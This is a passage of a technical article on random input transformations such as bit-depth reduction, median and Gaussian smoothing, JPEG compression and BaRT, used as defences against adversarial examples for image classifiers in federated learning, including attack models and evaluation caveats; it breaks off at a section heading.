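# Random Input Transformations as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples in Federated Learning

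## Federated learning, adversarial examples and where input transformations fit

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices or institutions hold separately. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data, such as photographs, messages or medical scans, and sends only the updated model to a central server. The server combines these updates into a shared global model, and each client's data stays where it is. Like centrally trained models, federated models can misclassify an input after a small, deliberate change, often one too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

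One family of defences changes the input before it reaches the model. A preprocessing step removes some of the image's fine detail by rounding colours to fewer levels (bit-depth reduction), replacing each pixel with a value computed from its neighbours (local smoothing), or applying JPEG compression. This is meant to remove the attacker's change while keeping the object recognisable. Many versions also choose the type or strength of the transformation at random for each input, so that an attacker cannot know exactly how a given image will be changed. How much protection this gives a federated model depends on how clients build the model and who can inspect it.

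### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They also proposed federated averaging (FedAvg), which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes as the most widely used way to combine client models. Each training round goes as follows.

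1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the $K$ clients and sends each of them the current global weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into small batches, makes $E$ passes over them, and after each batch $b$ takes a gradient step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate.
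3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server and keeps the data.
4. The server takes a weighted average over the set $S_t$ of clients that trained:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

A client with 600 examples therefore counts three times as much as a client with 200. (McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all $K$ clients, which fits only the case where every client takes part. With a sample of clients, the fractions have to add up to one over the sample.)

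Step 2 is meant to reduce communication. Phones have slow uplinks and fairly fast processors, so it makes sense to do a lot of local training between exchanges. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training on the pooled data took 99,000 gradient updates, each of which would have required a round of communication in a federated system. Averaging weights works only because the clients begin each round from the same weights. When the researchers averaged two digit classifiers, the result was better than either classifier if both had started from the same weights, but bad if they had started from different random weights. The algorithm therefore depends on sending every client the same model, which matters later for security.

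Data usually differ from client to client. If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's average loss $F_k(w)$ would equal the overall loss $f(w)$ in expectation. This is the independent and identically distributed (IID) case. McMahan and colleagues use "non-IID" for everything else, including cases where $F_k$ is an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish between differences in labels, features and quantity. The handwriting dataset FEMNIST has all three to some degree, since each client is one writer. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point to its distinct handwriting styles and widely varying amounts of data per person.

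Most experiments create the unevenness artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits. With one choice of batch size and local passes, their convolutional network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on IID data and 229 on this split, which they called pathological. However, uneven data do not always slow training. On a text-prediction task built from Shakespeare's plays, the same settings took 192 rounds on shuffled data and only 41 when each client held the lines of one character. McMahan and colleagues guess that a few characters with very long parts made local training unusually valuable. Judging how hard a federated experiment is therefore requires knowing how the data were split, not just that they were non-IID.

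### How attackers build adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small perturbation budget $\epsilon$, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies it. Image studies most often use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some studies instead use the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the overall size of the change and lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. Budgets in the two norms are on different scales, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 cannot be compared directly with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

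Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the linearity of neural networks. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The change to each input stays small, but the total grows with $n$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, $n$ is 3,072, and a budget of 8/255 changes the sum by about $96m$. Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum, because its contributions mostly cancel. The perturbation works because it is aligned with the model, which suggests that a transformation may only need to disturb this alignment, without restoring the original image.

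The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this idea to a whole network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes one full-size step in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

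$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. Without the projection, these steps could change a pixel by up to 20/255.

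Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up as a working assumption for ordinary networks, but it depends on the gradients being informative. A rounding step in front of the model can make them useless without making the model any safer.

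*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) differs from both in looking for the smallest change that flips the label, instead of using a fixed perturbation budget. It repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations were about a fifth of the size that FGSM needed. Its examples end up barely across the boundary, so almost any disturbance of the image would probably push many of them back. Good results against DeepFool alone are therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

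### What the attacker does, and what the attacker knows

The attacks above are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model and are the kind that input transformations address. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides poisoning into data poisoning, where for example a client swaps the labels on its images, and model poisoning, where a client tampers directly with the learning process or the update. Defences against poisoning mostly sit at the server, which can discard suspicious updates. They are little help against evasion, because the attacker may send honest updates throughout training and then do all the work on its own machine.

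Evasion attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or mount a transfer attack, crafting the input on a substitute model in the hope that it also fools the target. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that transfer often succeeds because models with different architectures and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that researchers use these labels loosely, so it is safer to check exactly what the attacker could see in each experiment.

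The most important question about a preprocessing defence is whether the attacker took the preprocessing into account. Write $f$ for the model and $T$ for the transformation, so that the defended system computes $f(T(x))$. An attacker with full access to the weights may still run PGD on $f$ alone, ignoring $T$, and many papers have reported the result as white-box robustness. An adaptive attacker attacks the whole of $f(T(x))$ and redesigns the attack where $T$ interferes with it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that even a black-box attacker may normally know that a defence is in place. They add that they had defined the unaware attacker in earlier work only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks necessary but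 of "very limited utility". They follow the cryptographers' standard of assuming that the attacker knows the method and keeping secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. Fresh randomness at inference qualifies as such a secret, provided the attacker knows the distribution it comes from.

In federated learning, the server sends the global model to the clients in every round, so anyone who joins as a client gets the weights needed for a white-box attack. Both *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) and *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) conclude from this that federated systems need defences against white-box evasion more than models kept on a company's server do.

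*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spam filter. A malicious client uses its own copy of the filter to write messages that get past it, then sends them to other clients, whose filters are identical. An outsider would first have to train a substitute model. The insider's advantage shrinks only if the clients have different models. This is the case in personalised federated learning, where each client adapts the shared model to its own data and the attacker has only partial, or "grey-box", knowledge of the victim's model.

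If clients run the transformation on their own devices, a malicious client has its code and settings as well as the model's weights. It lacks only the random draw that the victim's device will make for a particular image. Any protection the transformation offers against an insider in a federated system must therefore come from that draw or from the information the transformation destroys.

### Clean and robust accuracy

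Two numbers describe how a defence performs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attacker has altered the inputs, with a stated attack and a stated budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i') = y_i\big]$$

The count covers the whole attacked test set or a sample of it, including images on which the attack failed, as *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) explains. For a defended model, $f(T(x_i'))$ replaces $f(x_i')$. If $T$ is random, the model may classify the same image correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next, so a single pass gives a somewhat noisy figure.

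Measured robust accuracy tends to overestimate a model's true robustness. Nobody can compute the worst allowed perturbation of an image exactly, so the test uses the perturbation an attack finds, and a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy. On the same images, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transfer attacks. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little without the attack and perturbation budget used to measure it. Clean accuracy also matters because a transformation that discards detail does so on unperturbed images too, and these are most of what a deployed model receives.

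### Where a transformation can go

A client can apply a transformation to its training data, to the inputs it classifies once training is over, or to both. Writing $T_r$ for a transformation with random draw $r$:

| Placement | Clients train on | Model predicts from | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | $T_r(x)$ | $x$ | Make the model rely less on fine detail |
| Inference inputs only | $x$ | $T_r(x)$ | Remove or disturb the perturbation before it reaches the model |
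| Both | $T_r(x)$ | $T_r(x)$ | Disturb the perturbation and keep clean accuracy up |

Transforming only the training data works like data augmentation, the common practice of training a model on shifted or recoloured copies of its images. The attacker's change remains in the image at inference, so any gain must come from what the model has learned. An early experiment gives reason for doubt. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of the same size as the attacker's budget. Error on FGSM examples was 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, against 89.4% for a similar model trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Lossy transformations such as compression remove detail instead of adding noise, so this result does not settle whether they would help, but it does suggest that training on random distortions prepares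 a model poorly for distortions chosen by an attacker.

Transforming inputs only at inference requires no retraining, so every client can add the step to a finished global model. The intuition goes back to another remark by Goodfellow and colleagues, that an 8-bit image already discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A coarser representation raises that threshold. However, the model then receives blurred or blocky images of a kind it may never have met in training, and it may misclassify some that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

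Using the transformation in both training and classification is meant to recover that loss, since the model learns on the same sort of image that it will later classify. In a federated system this takes some coordination. The server never holds the data, so each client has to transform its own, and the server cannot easily check that the client did. Clients that use different settings would also add a new difference between datasets that may already be uneven. However, the transformation adds nothing to what clients send, and a malicious client that skips it in training does not switch it off on anyone else's device.

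The main alternative is federated adversarial training, in which clients also train on adversarial examples that they generate locally. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were the first to study it. The goal is the one Mądry and colleagues set for central training, to find weights that minimise the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

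In adversarial training, a client runs PGD against its current copy of the model to alter the first $m$ examples in each batch of $N$, leaves the other $N-m$ clean, and computes its gradient step on the mixture. The server then averages the clients' results as in ordinary FedAvg. A ratio $m/N$ of one half is a common starting point. Unlike random degradation, this trains the model on the kind of input an attacker would produce, but ten-step PGD adds ten gradient computations for every altered example, and the client may be a phone. A transformation takes one pass over the image and little computation, and a client can use it alongside adversarial training or instead of it.

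## How the three transformations work and how they are made random

Bit-depth reduction, smoothing and JPEG compression discard different kinds of detail. Bit-depth reduction processes each colour value separately, smoothing combines a pixel with others that are nearby or similar, and JPEG compression works on the pattern across each 8-by-8 block of pixels. One transformation can therefore remove a perturbation that another leaves unchanged or amplifies.

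### Bit-depth reduction

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, cut this to $i$ bits as follows. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, they multiply each value by $2^i-1$, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by $2^i-1$ again:

$$T_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

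The output stays on the 0-to-1 scale, so the model needs no change. At one bit, the image becomes pure black and white, with a cutoff at 0.5. For colour photographs, Xu and colleagues found 4-bit versions hard to tell from the originals and saw visible loss below that. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) reduced images to 3 bits and tested JPEG at quality 75 as a separate defence. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still uses both settings as comparison methods.

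On a scale from 0 to 255, 3 bits leave eight levels about 36.4 (255/7) apart: 0, 36.4, 72.9, 109.3 and so on. If an attacker adds 8 to a pixel of value 100, both 100 and 108 round to 109.3, and the change disappears. But if the pixel starts at 88, it rounds to 72.9 while 96 rounds to 109.3, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 36.4.

The second pixel was unlucky, because the boundary between the two levels lies at 91.1 and the attacker pushed the pixel across it. If pixel values are spread evenly, this happens to 8/36.4, or about 22%, of them. The other 78% of the changes vanish, and the average change is 0.22 × 36.4, which is 8 again. The same holds at every bit depth:

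| Bits | Step between levels | Share of pixels that a change of 8 pushes across a boundary | What 88 → 96 becomes | What 100 → 108 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 22% | 36.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 47% | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 97% | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Rounding erases most of the small changes but concentrates the same total on the remaining pixels, so "removing" the perturbation is a misleading description, at least for an image with evenly spread values. Measured by root mean square, as in the $\ell_2$ norm, 3-bit rounding makes the perturbation about twice as large (17 against 8).

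Rounding also never reverses a change. If the attacker raised a pixel, it rounds to the same value as the clean pixel or a higher one. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples, 3,072 changes of 8/255 add up to a shift of about 96 times the average weight. After 3-bit rounding, roughly 675 changes of 36.4/255 produce the same shift on average. Rounding would therefore give almost no protection if networks were exactly linear, so any protection found in experiments must come from something else. One possibility is that rounding also changes the clean part of the image by up to 18 levels per pixel, which may be enough to undo a minimal perturbation like DeepFool's.

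Rounding does remove small perturbations when pixel values are far from the boundaries. The handwritten digits of MNIST are almost entirely black or white, and the one-bit cutoff is halfway between the two. The FGSM examples that Xu and colleagues built on MNIST changed no pixel by more than about 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0. Rounding does nothing against an attack that moves a few pixels across nearly the whole range.

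Xu and colleagues also describe the worst case, in which an attacker sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but one-bit rounding turns the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes, because a difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 1. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns more generally that a badly built transformation of this kind "may enlarge the perturbation". The same 3-bit setting could therefore protect a client that holds scanned forms but do little for one that holds photographs.

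### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from several pixels. Xu and colleagues mostly used a median filter, which slides a small window over the image and outputs the middle value in the window. Their smallest window is 2 by 2 and covers the pixel and its left, upper and upper-left neighbours. When a window holds an even number of values, the filter takes the larger of the two middle ones. At the borders, it mirrors the image to fill the window. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), concentrated on the 2-by-2 version because it was almost always the best choice in preliminary tests against the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong attack that uses optimisation to search for small perturbations.

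If an attacker raises one pixel from 100 to 180 in a flat grey area, every window containing that pixel holds 100, 100, 100 and 180. The filter outputs the larger of the two middle values, which is 100, so the change disappears. This is why median filters work well on isolated specks, and why Xu and colleagues found them particularly effective against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount.

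An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes nearly every pixel a little. Suppose it turns the same grey area into a checkerboard of 92 and 108. Every window now holds two pixels of each value, and the filter outputs 108 everywhere. This removes the checkerboard but still leaves every pixel off by 8 levels.

On a flat area, a median filter can't shrink this kind of perturbation, because it only returns values that were already in the window. It flips the sign of the perturbation at some pixels, whereas rounding keeps the direction of every surviving change and alters its size. If the attacker's signs were independent from pixel to pixel, the 2-by-2 filter would flip about 31% of them, and a linear unit would receive about 38% of the change the attacker intended. These figures are only illustrative, because real perturbations are not independent from pixel to pixel.

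The filter damages clean images too. The 2-by-2 version deletes a dark line one pixel wide on a light background and makes a bright line twice as wide. On a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, a line one pixel wide could be a bird's leg.

A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average instead, with weights that fall off with distance:

$$T_\sigma(x)_{i,j} = \sum_{u,v} G_\sigma(u,v)\, x_{i-u,\,j-v}, \qquad G_\sigma(u,v) \propto e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

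The weights add up to one, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur in pixels. Averaging mainly shrinks perturbations that change sign quickly. With $\sigma = 1$, a pattern of +8 and −8 in alternating columns drops to about 0.1, while a ripple of the same height that repeats every 16 pixels keeps about 93% of its height. The Gaussian filter also blurs the outlines of objects, which a median filter mostly preserves. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues found the median filter more effective than Gaussian or mean smoothing.

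Non-local means is a third kind of smoothing, and not strictly a local one. It compares the small patch around each pixel with other patches in a larger search area, and averages over those that look alike. In its usual form, the output at pixel $p$ is

$$T(x)_p = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,x_q}{\sum_q w(p,q)}, \qquad w(p,q) = e^{-\lVert P_p - P_q\rVert^2/h^2}$$

where $P_p$ is the patch around $p$ and $h$ is the filter strength. Xu and colleagues write "11-3-4" for an 11-by-11 search area, 3-by-3 patches and strength 4, which is what they used on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that the noise averages to zero over similar patches. This is reasonable for the noise of a camera sensor and less so for an attacker's changes, which may well be similar wherever the image is similar.

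Xu and colleagues used these filters to build a detector called feature squeezing. It runs the model on the original image and on one or more filtered, or "squeezed", versions, then compares the predictions. If they differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Otherwise it returns the prediction. The idea is that rounding or smoothing barely changes the prediction for a clean image but changes it a lot for a manipulated one. Xu and colleagues explicitly did not recommend a single filter as a defence on its own, and gave the grey image as their reason. Many later defences still put a single filter in front of the model and accept its prediction.

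### JPEG compression

JPEG separates an image into slowly varying and quickly varying patterns, then stores the quickly varying ones less precisely because people hardly notice them. *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue et al., 2018) describes the steps.

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Reduce the resolution of the colour channels, to which the eye is less sensitive.
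3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block.
4. Divide each of the 64 resulting numbers by an entry in a quantisation table and round to a whole number.

The DCT rewrites a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. With 128 first subtracted from each value $f(a,b)$, the strength of pattern $(u,v)$ is

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{a=0}^{7}\sum_{b=0}^{7} f(a,b)\cos\frac{(2a+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2b+1)v\pi}{16}$$

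where $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C(u) = 1$ otherwise. $F(0,0)$ measures the average brightness of the block, and $F(7,7)$ measures the pattern that alternates fastest in both directions. Step 4 stores $\mathrm{round}(F(u,v)/Q(u,v))$. To decode, the software multiplies by $Q(u,v)$ again and inverts the transform. The DCT on its own loses nothing, so apart from the reduced colour resolution, almost all of the loss comes from the rounding.

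This is bit-depth reduction applied to wave patterns instead of pixels, with a different step for each pattern. In the JPEG standard's example table, the step for brightness is 16 at $F(0,0)$ and 99 at $F(7,7)$. Common JPEG software uses that table at quality 50, roughly halves the steps at quality 75 (to 8 and 50), and raises them to 40 and 248 at quality 20.

If an attacker changes every brightness value in a block by 8, up or down at random, the DCT spreads the change evenly and each of the 64 coefficients typically moves by about 8. In a clean photograph the fastest patterns are usually weak, and $F(7,7)$ is close to zero. At quality 75, JPEG rounds any value of $F(7,7)$ between −25 and 25 to zero, so the attacker's change disappears. But the rounding steps for the slowest patterns are about 5 to 8, so much of the change survives there.

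If the attacker instead raises the whole block by 8, $F(0,0)$ rises by 64, which is exactly eight steps of 8, so the change survives rounding. One-bit rounding cleans up MNIST digits because the clean values are far from a rounding boundary. JPEG removes perturbations for the same reason, but its clean values are far from a boundary only for the fast patterns.

Rounding also interferes with attacks more superficially, by blocking the gradients that an attack like PGD needs through the whole pipeline. Its output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero. Das and colleagues count this in favour of JPEG, since an attacker can only estimate the transformation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) instead treats it as a problem for evaluation, because many defences contain steps without usable gradients. Attackers have since found good estimates,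 so the missing gradient is weak protection.

### The assumption that perturbations are high-frequency

The case for JPEG and smoothing assumes that the attacker's changes are mostly high-frequency, meaning that they vary rapidly across the image. Das and colleagues argue that attacks are not designed to keep an image's frequency content natural, so they tend to add high frequencies that quantisation can remove. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) provides some evidence for this. It found that both white-box and black-box attackers focus mainly on high-frequency components, and that ordinarily trained models rely on those components more than robust models do.

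In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every test image, subtracted the original image to isolate the perturbation, and averaged the frequency content over the successful attacks. For an ordinarily trained model, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency by comparison with natural images, which are concentrated in the low frequencies. A filter that removes only the high frequencies would therefore leave a good part of the perturbation.

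They also measured how sensitive a model is to each frequency by adding one wave pattern at a time, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the error rate. The ordinarily trained model made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. (*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with the same finding.) Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker could easily find errors in the low frequencies, and that nobody should expect JPEG to withstand worst-case perturbations. They infer this from fixed patterns, but an optimised attack would do more damage, so their conclusion is probably conservative.

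Later work supports Yin and colleagues. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the low-frequency and high-frequency parts each still did serious damage. The frequencies an attack used also depended on the dataset and the model. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that attackers end up using high frequencies because smaller perturbations succeed there. If so, a filter that blocks high frequencies forces attackers to use larger perturbations but does not stop attacks at other frequencies.

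High frequencies also carry real information. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on images that contain only high frequencies and look almost blank to a person, and the models still reached 50% accuracy. JPEG's quantisation table suits human vision, so it may discard information that is useful to a network. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) describes Feature Distillation, a JPEG variant that addresses this by using small quantisation steps for the frequencies that matter most to a network's accuracy and large steps for the rest.

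Adversarial training weakens the assumption further. When Yin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model, the perturbations shifted to lower frequencies and resembled natural images. JPEG or a Gaussian filter should therefore remove less of the perturbation when clients have already done federated adversarial training, so adding up the separate gains would probably overstate the combined benefit. None of this applies directly to bit-depth reduction, which is not a frequency filter and can add sharp edges where a smooth gradient crosses a rounding boundary.

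### Adding randomness

A malicious client can test its images against a fixed transformation as often as it likes, but it cannot see the random value $r$ that another client's device draws for a stochastic transformation $T_r$.

The simplest version randomises only the transformation's strength. If a device picks between 2 and 5 bits at random, the change from 88 to 96 becomes 0, 36.4, 17 or 8.2, and the attacker can't know which. A device can also randomise the width of a smoothing filter or the JPEG quality. But this doesn't help when every setting lets the perturbation through, as when a Gaussian filter of any moderate width passes a slow ripple.

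SHIELD, by Das and colleagues, randomly picks a JPEG quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each 8-by-8 block of the image. High-quality blocks keep the image's content, and low-quality blocks lose more of the perturbation. Das and colleagues also "vaccinate" their models by retraining one model on compressed images at each quality, then combine the models' predictions. In a federated system, each extra model would add to what clients have to train and send.

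A 299-by-299 image has about 1,400 blocks, so the number of possible patterns is enormous, but that number is a poor measure of how hard the defence is to beat. Each block can take only four forms, so an attacker's changes survive every pattern if they survive all four forms in every block. With common JPEG software, the rounding step for the coefficient that stores a block's average brightness is about 40, 20, 13 and 6 at the four qualities. Raising a whole block by 8 shifts that coefficient by 64, so some of the change gets through at any of the four qualities.

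Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, discard almost nothing and move the image around instead. Their method enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 canvas. An image of size $s$ fits in $(331-s+1)^2$ positions, which gives

$$\sum_{s=299}^{330}(331-s+1)^2 = 12{,}528$$

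patterns. They are not equally likely if the device picks the size uniformly, since an image of size 299 has 1,089 possible positions and one of size 330 has only four. Xie and colleagues reason that an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one exact input, so a small shift or rescaling breaks the fit. The method needs no retraining. They thought it impractical for an attacker to optimise against all 12,528 patterns. Attackers later showed that a modest random sample of patterns is enough.

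Guo and colleagues proposed two more elaborate transformations. One drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image with the least fine-scale variation that fits the rest. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of clean images, choosing each patch at random from the ten closest matches in a database of a million. Das and colleagues object that both are slow. Quilting has another drawback in federated learning, because someone would have to build the database from public images or ask clients to share patches of their own.

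*Barrage of Random Transforms*, or BaRT, takes randomisation furthest. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, proposed combining many individually weak defences at random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a reply to expectation over transformation, an attack that optimises a perturbation over many random draws and copes well with a moderate set of transformations. BaRT has ten groups, which *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists as colour precision reduction, JPEG noise, swirl, noise injection, Fourier perturbation, zoom, colour space, contrast, greyscale and denoising. For each image it

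1. picks $k$ of the $n$ groups at random,
2. draws the settings of each chosen transformation at random, and
3. applies the transformations one after another in a random order.

This gives $n!/(n-k)!$ sequences, or 30,240 for five groups out of ten, before counting the settings. Each step is fairly mild. JPEG quality lies between 55 and 95, and the coarsest colour rounding is slightly finer than 3 bits. The designers chose the ranges by eye on ten training images, widening them only while they could still recognise the picture.

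The order of the steps matters because each one changes the input to the next. If an image's columns alternate between pixel values of 88 and 96, blurring first gives about 92 everywhere, which 3-bit rounding turns into 109.3. Rounding first gives columns of 72.9 and 109.3, which blur to about 91.1. The two orders produce flat areas that differ by about 18 levels. Stacking more transformations also significantly lowers accuracy on clean images, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). Mahmood and colleagues found that BaRT needs a retrained network to reach acceptable clean accuracy.

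### Averaging over several draws

A device can also make $M$ draws, classify each version and average the predictions:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(T_{r_m}(x)\big)$$

Guo and colleagues do this with 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, each scaled back up to 224 by 224. (Xie and colleagues also ran their defence three times, but they averaged the accuracy of the three runs to get a steadier measurement. The predictions stayed separate.)

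Averaging over several random draws makes the answer depend less on any single draw, which can help either the defender or the attacker. Suppose there are two classes and an adversarial image fools the model on 40% of draws. A single draw is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 independent draws is right about 85% of the time. If the image fools the model on 60% of draws, the same vote cuts the chance of a correct answer from 40% to about 15%. Averaging should recover accuracy on clean images, which the model usually gets right on most draws. Consistent with this, averaging over up to 13 draws in BaRT's own tests brought clean accuracy back to the level of the undefended network but did not improve top-1 accuracy under PGD.

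Averaging also reduces the protection gained by keeping the draws secret. As $M$ grows, $\bar f$ approaches the average over all possible draws, which is a fixed function. An attacker who knows the distribution can estimate this function from their own draws without learning the victim's. A defence should therefore use few draws if it relies on their being unpredictable, although it needs many if it relies on a stable majority.

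The distribution classifier that Mahmood and colleagues describe keeps more information than an average does. It transforms the input many times and passes the model's outputs for all the versions to a second classifier, which makes the final prediction. Both approaches run the model once per draw, so 13 draws on a phone take 13 times the computation of a single prediction.

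## Gains and costs measured on centrally trained models

Most of the evidence for input transformations comes from models trained in one place on pooled data. The researcher attacks a trained classifier, passes the attacked images through the transformation, and counts how many the classifier now gets right. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used convolutional networks of that period, so their percentages are out of date. They still show how much each transformation lowers accuracy on clean images, and how that loss grows as the transformation gets stronger.

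The value of the robust accuracy figures depends on what the attacker knew. Xu et al., Guo et al. and Das et al. measured accuracy against attackers who did not know about the transformation. Zhang and Gao (2021) did the same in all but one of the tests in *Countering Adversarial Examples*. Raff et al. tested their random defence, BaRT, against an attacker with full knowledge.

| Experiment | Did the attacker have the weights of the model under test? | Did the attacker know of the transformation? |
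|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: rounding and smoothing | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues: ordinary model | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues: retrained model, attack built on the ordinary one | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues: retrained model, attack built on it | Yes | No |
| Das and colleagues: JPEG or median filter alone | Yes | No |
| Das and colleagues: SHIELD | No | No |
| Zhang and Gao: JPEG, main test | Yes | No |
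| Zhang and Gao: JPEG, final test | Yes | Yes |
| Raff and colleagues: BaRT | Yes | Yes |

Where the last column is "no", the robust accuracy is an upper bound, and the true figure can be far lower. In Zhang and Gao's final test, a model whose inputs were compressed with JPEG at quality 75 had 1% accuracy against an attack that took the compression into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an attack that beat one-bit rounding on every MNIST image tested, although the changes had to be almost three times as large as without rounding. Clean accuracy doesn't have this problem because it is measured without an attack.

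### Rounding and smoothing

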